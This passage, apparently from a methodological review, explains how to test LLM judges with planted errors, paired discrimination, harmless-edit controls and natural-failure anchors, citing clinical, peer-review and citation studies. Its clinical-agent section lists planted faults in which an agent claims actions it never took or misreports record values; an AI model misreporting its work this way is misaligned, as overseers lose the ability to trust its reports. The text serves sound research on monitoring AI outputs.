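6. Clinicians review a sample of the answers that passed.

**Would an expert reject the altered answer?** Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change diagnosis or management. The two reviewers of an answer agreed 69% of the time, and least often when the error was invented evidence. For example, one altered answer cited a made-up study for a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's treatment, while a doctor thought the patient might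 consent because of it.

Both reviewers knew that the citation was false, so they disagreed about the grading standard. Many rubrics would fail an answer with an invented source even if the source had no effect on treatment. Experts who check the negatives should therefore apply the same criteria as the evaluator.

Skipping this check can make a good evaluator look bad. If a fifth of the negatives are actually acceptable, an evaluator that catches 90% of the real failures and correctly accepts the acceptable texts would appear to catch only 72%. A fifth is realistic. Sultan and colleagues inspected 100 of their reordered paragraphs and found problems with 20: ten came from texts with no dependent events to swap, five were incoherent, and in five GPT-4 had swapped the wrong events.

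The original answer also needs checking. If it already contains a serious mistake, an evaluator may reject both versions without noticing the planted error. Farrow and colleagues did not verify that o3's answers were free of errors.

**Did anything else change?** Limits on the size of an edit work well for a dose or a date, but some errors need more words. Farrow and colleagues' pipeline lets an edit replace up to 75 tokens to create a missed contraindication, which leaves more room for accidental changes in tone or detail. Errors in agent transcripts are even harder to confine, because changing one step usually requires changing later ones. In samples of 100, people judged about 98% of the alterations in Qiu and colleagues' factual texts valid, but only 92% in their English agent transcripts and 84% in the Chinese ones. An evaluator might also react to the editing itself, which controls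 with harmless edits can reveal. Gharsallah and colleagues had no such controls and name them as the next step.

**Is it fluent?** If altered texts are clumsier than the originals, an evaluator may reject them for their wording rather than their errors. Qiu and colleagues checked for this by comparing perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. In Chinese, the average was almost the same for altered and original texts (16.74 and 16.67). In English, it was about 10% higher for the altered ones (12.14 and 11.05). Averages can hide awkward individual examples, so people should read a sample as well. For formal languages, a program can do part of this check. Wang and colleagues discarded every altered statement that Lean would not compile, so that no evaluator could reject one for a syntax error.

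Even a fluent negative example can differ from correct answers in ways unrelated to its error. Many of the correct answers in MedHallu come from research abstracts and use phrases such as "our findings", which make little sense without the abstract. The false answers, which a language model wrote, seldom do this. Farrow and colleagues found that 510 of 1,000 correct answers depended on their abstract in this way, compared with only 71 of the false ones.

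A rule that rejected every answer without such a reference would catch about 93% of the false answers but also reject 49% of the correct ones. It would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.72 without using any medical knowledge. Farrow and colleagues removed the 510 pairs before using the benchmark. Testers can similarly check whether length, confidence or a few stock phrases distinguish their negatives from the originals.

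The layout of a test can also give away the answer. In one version of their test, Sultan and colleagues asked people and models to pick the true analogy from four paragraphs. If only the true analogy had a reordered version among the options, the answer would always be one of the two paragraphs that looked alike. They therefore included a reordered version of one of the wrong options too.

**Which model made the negatives?** If the same model makes the negatives and evaluates them, the result is hard to interpret. The model may detect its own errors easily, or it may accept them because it generated errors that it rates as plausible. Farrow and colleagues used separate models to write the answers, plant errors in them, check them and grade them, and repeated the HealthBench experiment with errors from two other models. The separation was incomplete, because the models that wrote, checked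 and graded the answers all came from OpenAI.

Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to plant errors and then to classify them as a check. About 93% of the altered statements that compiled passed this check, but part of that agreement may be the model's consistency with itself. A manual check, which found 98% of 200 labels correct, is better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the models tested. It did not outperform the other leading models, but its result might have been different on errors from another source.

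Checks by language models can also make a test too easy. If a model must find each error unaided, the set will leave out the errors that models miss. The checking model should instead be given the original and altered versions together, as in Wang and colleagues' pipeline, so that it only has to confirm a known change. Experts can then concentrate on the examples with uncertain results and a random sample of those the model approved.

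## How is sensitivity to controlled negatives measured?

In a sensitivity test, the evaluator judges each original output and its altered version separately, under the same conditions as ordinary use, and its rejections are recorded. The failure detection rate on the altered versions means little by itself, because an evaluator that rejects everything scores 100%.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested an evaluator built on Llama 3.1 8B in a simulated customer-support desk. The test set had 100 correct runs by a scripted agent and 300 copies that each contained one fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The evaluator caught 99% of the faults but also rejected all 100 correct runs.

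A detection rate can also mislead because an evaluator can reject a faulty run without detecting the fault. Another of Mohammadi's evaluators saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types left both unchanged, so the evaluator could not detect them, yet it rejected 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the fault type. It tended to reject runs that ended in a refund, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, and its detection rates were highest for faults that can only occur when a refund is due. Two months later, Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software running the same model and prompt, and the rates fell to 20% to 26%.

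### Paired discrimination

Comparing each altered output with its own original solves this problem. Paired discrimination is the number of pairs in which the evaluator rejects only the altered version, minus the number in which it rejects only the original, divided by the number of all pairs. Suppose an evaluator gives these verdicts on 20 pairs:

| | Altered version rejected | Altered version accepted | Total |
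|---|---|---|---|
| Original rejected | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Original accepted | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The detection rate is 15/20, or 75%, but paired discrimination is (9 − 1)/20 = 0.40. The six pairs in which the evaluator rejected both versions add nothing to the numerator, because it rejected those outputs even without the planted error. Paired discrimination also equals the detection rate minus the share of originals rejected (75% − 35%). It is 1 if the evaluator accepts every original and rejects every altered version, and 0 if it rejects both equally often.

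Subtracting the one pair in which the evaluator rejected only the original corrects for random variation. An evaluator with unstable verdicts will reject only the altered version by chance about as often as it rejects only the original by chance, so the two cancel on average.

Youden's J has the same form as paired discrimination, but its false-alarm rate can come from any acceptable outputs. Paired discrimination uses the original versions of the altered outputs, so the altered and original outputs have the same topics, lengths and difficulty.

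Only ten of the 20 pairs in the example show a difference between the two versions, and those ten split nine to one. If the errors had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.66.

The uncertainty is greater when the pairs resemble each other. One of Mohammadi's fault types added an invented promise to the agent's reply, but its 50 examples used only four different sentences. An evaluator that saw every step of the run detected one of these sentences in all eight of its examples, and detected the other three in only one of the remaining 42. Its paired discrimination of 0.18 therefore depended mostly on how often that one sentence appeared.

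Some studies use the term "paired discrimination" for a different scale. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of pairs in which the altered version scores lower, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5 on that scale. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the 0.40 in the example becomes (1 + 0.40)/2 = 0.70.

### Harmless edits, matched controls and repeated runs

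Harmless-edit controls show how much of a result comes from editing alone. Suppose the testers also make a harmless edit to each of the 20 originals. If the evaluator rejects seven originals and eight of the harmlessly edited versions, editing alone accounts for 0.05 of the 0.40. If it rejects 14 of the edited versions, editing alone accounts for 0.35, and the errors add only 0.05.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that results on harmless edits and planted errors need to be reported separately. An evaluator that never changes its verdict passes every harmless-edit test and fails every planted-error test, while one that changes its verdict after any edit does the opposite. Averaging the two results would give both evaluators 50%.

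Chen and colleagues tested how well seven language models judge whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. They compared each model's verdicts before and after two kinds of edits. Harmless edits changed formatting, formality or word order, while the other edits made a claim too strong, for example by deleting "may" or by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. The researchers set each model's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim too strong.

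People should also check that edits meant to be harmless don't change the claim. Chen and colleagues' first attempts to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning added phrases such as "as is well known", which the evidence did not support. Three annotators labelled the edits, and for 67% of 46 lengthened sentences, a majority judged that the claim had changed. A program that blocked such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether a fuller description changes what a sentence claims. Chen and colleagues finally excluded both kinds of edit that lengthened sentences.

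Testers who suspect that an evaluator relies on a particular shortcut can design a control for it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether evaluators notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. It paired each faulty answer with a date control, which kept the same question and answer but moved the question's date to before the replacement, making the citation correct. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls, because it was rejecting old citations regardless of the question's date. Adding two worked examples to its prompt, one of which showed a correct answer being accepted, reduced these false alarms to five.

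Shah and colleagues also checked the reason for each objection, counting a fault as caught only if the evaluator stated that a newer standard had replaced the cited one. Reasons mattered most on correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never said the standard was out of date. Counting every objection would have made it look unable to tell current standards from old ones.

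Testers should also run the evaluator several times on unaltered outputs, because random variation inflates a simple count of changed verdicts, though it tends to cancel out in paired discrimination. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing evaluators that includes these repeated runs. In one audit, reordering the rubric's criteria changed 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores by more than the permitted one point. Repeated runs with no edit changed 4.0%, so reordering accounts for about 12 percentage points of the 15.9%. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) recommends the same baseline for measuring how much an evaluator's verdicts depend on prompt wording.

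An evaluator can give stable verdicts on repeated runs and still change them in response to irrelevant edits. When Gemma 3 4B chose the better of two answers to a search question, fewer than 1% of its verdicts differed between identical runs, but edits that should have made no difference changed about 14% to 16% of its verdicts.

### What the evaluator sees

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, published in November 2026, applied Mohammadi's paired design to AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated health-record system. The study started from 193 runs that had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based check. It made 416 copies with one fault each, covering eight types:

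- an action on the wrong patient
- a dose ten times too high or too low
- a wrong unit
- an ignored laboratory result
- a skipped laboratory check
- a misreported value
- a claim to have done something the agent had not done
- a wrong code for a test, drug or referral

Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero at the end of a decimal. Six open-weight models judged all the runs, and the amount of information they received varied by condition. The next table shows average results when their instructions included checking each step.

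| What the judges saw | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged by the fault | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With a more general instruction, the judges that saw only the final answer rejected 56% of correct runs and 89% of the faulty runs in the highest category of potential harm. None of those faults changed the final answer, so the judges had no evidence of them. A safety report that included only the 89% figure would have made these judges look very good at catching dangerous errors.

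An evaluator cannot detect an error that its input does not show. If a planted error leaves the input unchanged, the evaluator is equally likely to reject the faulty run and the correct one, so its expected paired discrimination is zero. A stronger model or a better prompt will not change this, although an evaluator that can look things up might find the missing evidence. Testers should therefore record whether each planted error is visible in the evaluator's input, and report results for visible and invisible errors separately. For example, an evaluator that receives the feedback given to a student but not the student's program cannot check whether the feedback identifies the real bug.

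Judges may also miss an error that appears in the text they are given. Judges given only the final answer did no better when the fault changed that answer, since a misreported laboratory value can look as plausible as the true one. Access to the record system's responses raised paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.64, because the judges could then compare the reported value with the record. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered discrimination by 0.18.

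The evaluator's instructions also affect sensitivity. On faults that did not change the reply, Mohammadi's evaluator had a paired discrimination of 1.00 when it was given every step and told to check each one, but 0.69 when it was given the same information and told to judge only the reply.

Extra information can make an evaluator worse. Shah and colleagues gave four evaluators the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new standard, sometimes with a line from a record of replacements. They then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

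| Evaluator | Faults caught from the texts alone, of 24 | Faults caught with the incomplete record, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

With a complete record, the same evaluators caught at least 47 of the 48 faults, so a test with only complete records would have missed the problem. Warning the evaluators that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for all of them except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. If an evaluator will rely on incomplete reference material in use, its sensitivity test should include such material.

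### Results by error type and severity

In the clinical study, judges given the full record, including the agent's reasoning, had a paired discrimination of 0.83 to 0.93 on wrong patients, doses, units and codes. They did worse on the other four types of fault, with a low of 0.45 for misreported values. In the two highest categories of potential harm, a majority of the judges missed 18 faults, all of them misreported values.

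In some of these misses, the judge identified the error but still accepted the run. The study reviewed 40 explanations for such acceptances, and nine mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. A team that finds this in its own evaluator could try stating in the rubric that any such contradiction is a failure.

Fox and colleagues found an even larger difference between error types when they tested evaluators of clinical notes that an AI system drafts from doctor-patient conversations. In 293 of their 495 pairs, the altered note omitted a fact established in the conversation. In the other 202, it contained an added or changed statement. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight evaluator designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on the added or changed statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 on the omissions.

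The design that did best on omissions would score about 0.76 on all 495 pairs. The same evaluator would have scored about 0.91 if nine in ten of the errors had been added or changed statements, even though it would be no better at detecting any type of error.

Fox and colleagues also broke down the results for omissions. The same design scored 0.69 when the omitted fact was missing from the whole note, but 0.53 when it still appeared elsewhere in the note. It scored 0.68 on critical facts and 0.57 on peripheral ones.

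Scores can also fall without changing any decision. At its fixed cut-off, this design rejected 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the sound notes, a difference too small to be useful.

The breakdown by error type helped Fox and colleagues find a partial remedy. A prompt that told the model to list the facts in the conversation first, and then check the note for each one, caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and rejected 6.2% of the sound notes. Asking the model several times and combining its answers had not worked well enough to be usable for detection on single notes.

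Severity is harder to study because testers often have few examples of the most dangerous errors. The clinical study had only 12 faults in its highest category, and nine of them were tenfold overdoses. Judges did better on this category than on the rest, but that may only mean dose errors are easy to spot. Five of the six judges caught all nine overdoses. The sixth, the medically trained MedGemma 27B, missed four. With only nine cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for its overdose detection rate is 21% to 86%. The study also assigned severity categories using fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed.

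### Invariant and directional tests

Several tools now build these tests for developers. They distinguish invariant edits, which should not change the verdict, from directional edits, which should change it in a known direction, usually towards rejection.

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) introduced an early example, FBI, in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. FBI contains 1,884 answers with planted flaws in 22 categories, such as wrong units and spelling mistakes, and 516 answers with harmless changes. The five evaluators they tested, now old, missed the flaws more than half the time on average.

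The evaluators rank differently when harmless changes are also considered. Given a correct answer for comparison, Llama-3-70B gave less than full marks to 99% of answers with factual errors, compared with 89% for GPT-4-Turbo. But Llama also marked down 87% of the answers with harmless changes, while GPT-4-Turbo marked down 37%. The gap between the two rates was therefore 12 points for Llama and 52 points for GPT-4-Turbo. The comparison is rough because the harmless changes also covered other kinds of answers, but Llama's high rate on factual errors clearly came mostly from strict marking.

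MAWILE, the tool from Hassell and colleagues, can edit the evaluator's prompt, its rubric and the question the AI system was answering, as well as the system's outputs. Its built-in catalogue has 16 invariant edits, such as a change of tone, and seven directional ones, such as inserting a factual error or replacing an answer with an unnecessary refusal. A language model makes most of the edits, and another checks them. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) offer a similar open-source tool in *Judge Reliability Harness*. None of the four evaluators they tested was reliable on all four benchmarks.

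Hassell and colleagues tested three evaluators on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The evaluators judged whether a solution was correct. Two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, each wrote a set of edits.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on unedited solutions | Directional edits detected (Qwen's edits) | Directional edits detected (Kimi's edits) | Verdicts changed by invariant edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
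| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 41% | 55% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 49% | 68% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 10% | 9% | 3.6–3.9% |

GPT-5.6 Luna was right about roughly 97% of the unedited solutions but detected only 41% to 55% of the edits meant to make a solution worse.

Some of these misses may be correct verdicts. MAWILE uses a model to confirm that an edit introduces the intended flaw, but a flaw does not necessarily make a solution incorrect. For example, an unsupported remark in an otherwise sound solution may not justify rejecting it.

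The detection rate also depended on which model wrote the edits. Switching between Qwen and Kimi changed it by 7.5 points on average across GSM8K and a second benchmark, and by 14 and 19 points for the two stronger evaluators on GSM8K. The switch changed the share of verdicts altered by invariant edits by only 0.5 points on average. Testers can get some idea of how much their own set of negatives affects the detection rate by using at least two models to write the edits.

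An evaluator that responds correctly to every edit may still be applying the wrong standard, as Hassell and colleagues acknowledge. MAWILE can run without expert labels by comparing the evaluator's verdict on each edited output with its verdict on the original. An evaluator that accepts a solution with faulty reasoning, then rejects a copy with an added arithmetic mistake, would pass this test even though it should have rejected both. Expert labels for the originals would expose this error, but they wouldn't show that the evaluator ignores a criterion none of the edits test. For example, an evaluator of letters to patients might accept every sound letter and reject every planted dose error, but still approve letters that patients can't understand. The test would miss this problem if it included no such letters.

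## Does catching constructed failures predict catching real ones?

If an evaluator rejects all 36 of a team's controlled negative examples, the exact 95% interval for its failure detection rate has a lower bound of 90%, but only for failures like those 36. To apply that result to the natural failures its system produces in ordinary use, the team has to assume that the evaluator catches them about as often. More controlled negatives can't test that assumption. If the evaluator catches 95% of controlled negatives but only 60% of natural failures, testing it on a thousand controlled negatives will estimate the 95% very precisely without revealing the lower rate.

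*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) reviews research on detecting hallucinations, which are statements that the available evidence doesn't support. Belikova and Rykov conclude that a detector's results on synthetic errors do not necessarily carry over to natural ones, because its score depends on which errors the benchmark contains. They base this conclusion on how researchers build benchmarks. The review's one experiment compares ways of scoring highlighted passages, so it doesn't measure how much detectors' performance differs between synthetic and natural errors.

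A detection rate from controlled negatives can be higher than the rate on real failures because the planted errors are more blatant than natural ones, or because they cover only the types that the testers thought of. Planted errors may also carry traces of how they were made, which let an evaluator reject them without noticing the error. The rate can also be too low, because a minimal edit puts only one wrong detail into a sound text, while a natural failure may have several. Some planted errors leave the output acceptable, and these also lower the rate if the checks at construction miss them.

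### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers have met this problem with diagnostic tests. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many tests looked excellent at first and later disappointed doctors. One example was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that researchers had hoped would reveal bowel cancer. They partly blamed the choice of patients. A cancer test looks good if researchers try it on people with advanced tumours and on healthy volunteers, but doctors need it for people with vague symptoms, some of whom have a small tumour and some a different illness. The change in a test's apparent accuracy from one mix of patients to another is called the spectrum effect.

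Lijmer and colleagues estimated its size in 1999 from 184 studies of diagnostic tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio was about three times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that compared known patients with a separate control group, often healthy people, as in studies of the mixed patients seen in practice. A test that is right for 80% of people with the disease and 80% of people without it has a ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 would make the test appear right about 87% of the time in both groups.

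A set of clearly damaged outputs and their clean originals resembles those inflated studies. If an evaluator catches 95% of blatant failures and 40% of subtle ones, its overall detection rate is 0.95*w* + 0.40(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share of failures that are blatant.

| Share of failures that are blatant | Overall failure detection rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% |
| 70% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 67.5% |
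| 20% | 51.0% |
| 10% | 45.5% |

A team that plants mostly blatant errors could report a detection rate of 89.5% for an evaluator that catches only 51% of its system's natural failures. The detection rate for natural failures can also fall without any change in the evaluator. If the system produces 50 blatant and 50 subtle failures a month and an update removes 40 of the blatant ones, the rate drops from 67.5% to about 49%, even though the evaluator misses slightly fewer failures each month.

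The share of failures an LLM evaluator catches also depends on the mix of failure types. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if bibliography entries were genuine. The benchmark has 2,526 entries, and the researchers made most of the false ones by altering real references or having a language model invent them. GPT-5.1 caught every entry with a nonexistent venue or placeholder authors, but did much worse when the authors came from a different paper or the title was wrong by a word or two. Overall it caught 84% of the false entries, but that figure depends on the benchmark having roughly equal numbers of each type, and real bibliographies may have a very different mix.

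Acceptable outputs also vary in how easy they are to judge. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in the main benchmark, which are mostly to papers from 2021 to 2023. It flagged 76% of a separate set of genuine references from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as invented. Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate stayed at about 7% on both sets when the researchers tested it in the same period. A team that tests an evaluator on a convenient set of acceptable outputs can therefore misjudge its false-alarm rate, even if the negatives are realistic.

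### Prompted evaluators on real errors

Few studies test the same LLM evaluator on both constructed and natural failures. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the closest comparisons. Its constructed failures are reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, in which a language model rewrote individual sentences to misrepresent the paper. To find natural failures, two experts compared 1,161 real reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 (1.7%) that contained genuine errors.

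The study tested both prompted LLMs and trained detectors, which learn from labelled examples. The detectors in the next table were trained only on constructed errors in reviews from one conference, and both tests used reviews from a second conference. The false-alarm rates on constructed data are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, assuming that half the reviews were altered, which is consistent with the other published figures.

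| Evaluator | Constructed errors caught | False alarms, constructed test | Real errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 61% | about 35% | 19 | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 92% | about 80% | 20 | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 85% | about 13% | 20 | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 87% | about 11% | 16 | 23.1% |

Both prompted models did worse on the constructed test than on the real reviews. Qwen3-32B caught 61% of the constructed errors but at least 19 of the 20 real ones. An evaluator with a 61% detection rate would do that well less than once in a thousand tries, so the real errors must have been easier for it, unless the prompts or the evidence it received differed between the tests. GPT-OSS-120B caught most errors in both tests, but it rejected about 80% of the sound reviews in the constructed test and only a third in the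 real one.

The way the experts found errors may explain part of this. People checking a long review against a technical paper are more likely to notice conspicuous errors, so the 20 the experts found may be easier to catch than the ones they missed. Missed errors would also make the evaluators' false-alarm rates look too high, because correctly flagging one would count as a false alarm.

The trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20 real errors after learning only from constructed ones, which looks like strong evidence of transfer. But with 20 cases, the exact lower confidence limit is 83%, so its detection rate on real errors could be the same as the 85% it achieved on constructed ones. Its false-alarm rate was higher on the real reviews than on the constructed ones, which may again be a spectrum effect. Lin and colleagues built the constructed set from reviews that agreed with the senior reviewer's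 summary, so its sound reviews were probably cleaner than average. They also found false alarms on sound reviews that quoted exaggerated claims from the papers.

The detector flagged 252 sound reviews along with the 20 faulty ones, so its precision was 20/272, or about 7%. A person would have to check nearly 14 flagged reviews to find each error. Precision was low mostly because errors were rare. Even if the detector had kept its 85% detection rate and 13% false-alarm rate from the constructed test, its precision on these reviews would have been only about 10%. Claude Opus 4.7, with a prompt and no special training, caught 17 of the 20 errors and raised three false alarms, for a precision of 85%. A comparison based only on the number of errors caught would have favored the trained detector, which caught all 20.

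Human reviewers wrote the real reviews in this comparison, although the benchmark is meant to check reviews that language models help to write. The results therefore support transfer from model-written errors to human ones. A team evaluating an AI system usually needs to know about errors that a model made by accident, and an evaluator that notices human misreadings may be better or worse at noticing those.

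HALLMARK suggests another reason real errors can be easier to catch. Its naturally occurring false references usually have several defects, while those made by altering a genuine reference rarely do. If an evaluator noticed each defect 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would catch 60% of references with one defect and 94% of those with three. Defects in the same reference are probably not independent, so the true difference would be smaller.

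It is still an open question whether the benchmark's constructed references are equivalent to real ones. Only 108 of its entries are false references from published papers, and some error types are over-represented among them. An extra set of 341 ChatGPT citations, which researchers checked by hand for an earlier study, adds 169 false ones.

Showing that two catch rates are equivalent takes more data than failing to find a difference between them. A common method is to choose a margin, such as five percentage points, and check that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of 108 real failures and 80% of a very large constructed set. The interval extends about six points either side of zero, which excludes a gap of ten points but not one of five. If the two rates were equal, a study would need about 550 real failures for an 80% chance of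 showing that they differ by less than five points. Most teams that resort to constructed failures have far fewer real ones.

### Gaps in trained detectors

Most of the other evidence comes from trained detectors. These results call for some caution, because a detector trained on constructed errors can learn their quirks. An LLM evaluator that only follows a prompt isn't trained on these errors, so the gap between its performance on constructed and real errors may be smaller. It may still react to features, such as length or style, that happen to accompany the constructed errors.

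Bourigault (2026), in *World Models in Words*, trained a model to prefer sound descriptions of physical scenes to flawed ones. Each training pair consisted of a valid description and a copy with one planted error, such as a reversed force or a wrong unit. The trained model preferred the valid description in 84% of pairs with familiar error types, 79% of pairs with types not seen in training, and 71% of pairs where the flawed description was a genuine model error. Chance is 50%, so the model kept about 70% of its advantage over chance when it moved from unfamiliar planted errors to natural ones.

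These percentages measure preferences between two descriptions, not failure detection. Bourigault attributes the drop to natural errors that are ambiguous or involve several steps, and warns that planted errors "can be too clean". Wrong labels may also contribute. A human audit found that 84% of the faults the study's automatic checker reported were genuine. If that checker selected the natural errors and the trained model performed at chance on the mislabelled ones, wrong labels alone would reduce an accuracy of 79% to about 74%.

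The size of the gap can depend on the type of constructed error. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sharpen poor brain scans and sometimes invent structures. It generated two kinds of false structure. Intrinsic errors contradict the original poor scan, while extrinsic errors are consistent with it but differ from the true anatomy. A trained image classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 on intrinsic errors, 0.77 on extrinsic errors and 0.73 on 300 real outputs from three image-sharpening models. Testing on extrinsic errors alone would therefore have predicted the real result fairly well, whereas using only intrinsic errors would have greatly overestimated it.

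The gap remained even when the generated errors looked realistic. Two experts tried to tell images with generated errors from ordinary reconstructions and were right 50.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. Uncertain labels may again account for some of the gap. When two experts marked false regions in 50 images, their kappa was only 0.30. Errors in the labels of real outputs would lower even a good classifier's AUROC.

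Constructed errors can also lead a team to choose the wrong evaluator. HalluGen introduces an image-quality measure that compares an output with the true image, and tests it with three image-recognition models. The three versions had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.76 on constructed intrinsic errors, but their order reversed on real errors, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.70 and 0.79. On constructed extrinsic errors they were almost equal, at 0.72 to 0.75, so neither constructed type identified the version that worked best on real outputs.

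### Traces of construction

An evaluator can detect planted errors by their style if the process that adds the errors also changes the writing. Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found this in detectors of false news in *Lost in Speech*. They trained the detectors on true articles, all written by humans, and altered, false versions, all written by language models, so a detector could do well by learning to recognise machine writing.

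To separate the two possibilities, they had a language model rewrite 290 truthful Russian articles with instructions to add no false information. They also collected human-written false stories that professional fact-checkers had debunked. The next table shows the share of each group that two detectors, ReMBERT and mDeBERTa, flagged as false.

| | ReMBERT, true articles | ReMBERT, false articles | mDeBERTa, true articles | mDeBERTa, false articles |
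|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 35% | 100% | 22% | 96% |
| Written by a language model | 100% | 99% | 59% | 89% |

The faithful rewrites work like harmless-edit controls. In the original constructed comparison, ReMBERT flagged 99% of the false articles and 35% of the true ones, a difference of 64 points. The difference disappeared when the true and false articles were both machine-written. ReMBERT would therefore be useless for checking an AI news writer, whose good and bad articles would all be machine-written. mDeBERTa kept a difference of 31 points, so it was responding to both style and content.

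A test on real misinformation alone would not have revealed the problem. Both detectors scored at least as well on the real false stories as on the constructed ones. For Russian, ReMBERT's macro-F1 was 0.82 on the real set and 0.79 on the constructed one. But the real false stories were claims in circulation, while the true articles came from established news outlets. Aristombayeva and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups therefore differ in source and style as well as in truth. Success on natural failures is much more convincing when the acceptable outputs come from the same system and kind of task as the failures.

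Traces can also come from the layout of a test. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods of detecting hallucinations, many of which read a language model's internal activity. Four of its six test sets put both the correct and the wrong answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own detector, DRIFT, reached 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the language model answered freely.

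DRIFT scored 0.91 on HaluBench, a collection of freely generated answers. That is better than the 0.62, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat it as evidence of real detection. But the program that compares wording scored 0.77 on HaluBench, well above chance, so part of DRIFT's score there may also come from differences in wording. On RAGTruth, another collection of freely generated answers, DRIFT did no better than chance.

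An LLM evaluator that is given one output at a time cannot exploit a prompt that contains both answers. It can still respond to wording that gives away the correct answers, such as the references to missing abstracts in MedHallu. The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 therefore shows how misleading an artefact can be, but it does not indicate how large the drop would be for a prompted evaluator.

### What supports transfer in a given case

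Some studies found that evaluators performed worse on real errors than on constructed ones, others found that they performed better, and some found both. The studies therefore don't provide a standard correction that a team could apply to its own results, so the team has to look for evidence about its own evaluator and system.

The most direct evidence comes from a small set of natural failures, kept separate from the constructed ones. Suppose an evaluator catches 95% of a large set of constructed failures but only six of ten natural ones. If its true rate on natural failures were also 95%, it would catch six or fewer of ten only about once in a thousand tries. Ten cases are then enough to show that the result on constructed failures does not transfer. Combining the two sets would hide this. If the evaluator caught 86 of 90 constructed failures and six of ten natural ones, the combined rate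 would be 92%.

A good result on a small anchor is less informative. An evaluator that catches only 70% of natural failures has a 15% chance of catching at least nine out of ten. With 20 natural failures, its chance of catching at least 19 is below 1%, so doubling a small anchor can be well worth the effort. The anchor should include failures that the evaluator had no part in finding. If natural failures are too rare, elicited failures from a model about as strong as the system are a reasonable substitute, though the way they were elicited may make some types of error more common.

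The anchor can also show whether the planted errors match natural failures in type and severity. Experts can classify each natural failure without knowing the evaluator's verdict, and the team can then weight its results on constructed failures to match that mix. If eight of the ten failures in an anchor are subtle, the evaluator that catches 95% of blatant and 40% of subtle failures has a weighted estimate of 51%. With only ten cases, the exact interval for the share of subtle failures runs from 44% to 97%, so the weighted estimate could be anywhere from about 41% to 71%.

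This adjustment assumes that the evaluator catches planted subtle errors as often as natural ones, which is less likely when the categories are broad. For example, "wrong number" could cover both a dose that contradicts the patient's record and a dose that is plausible but wrong. The team should also look at the individual misses. If a natural failure fits none of the planted types, no weighting can account for it, and the team needs a new type of negative.

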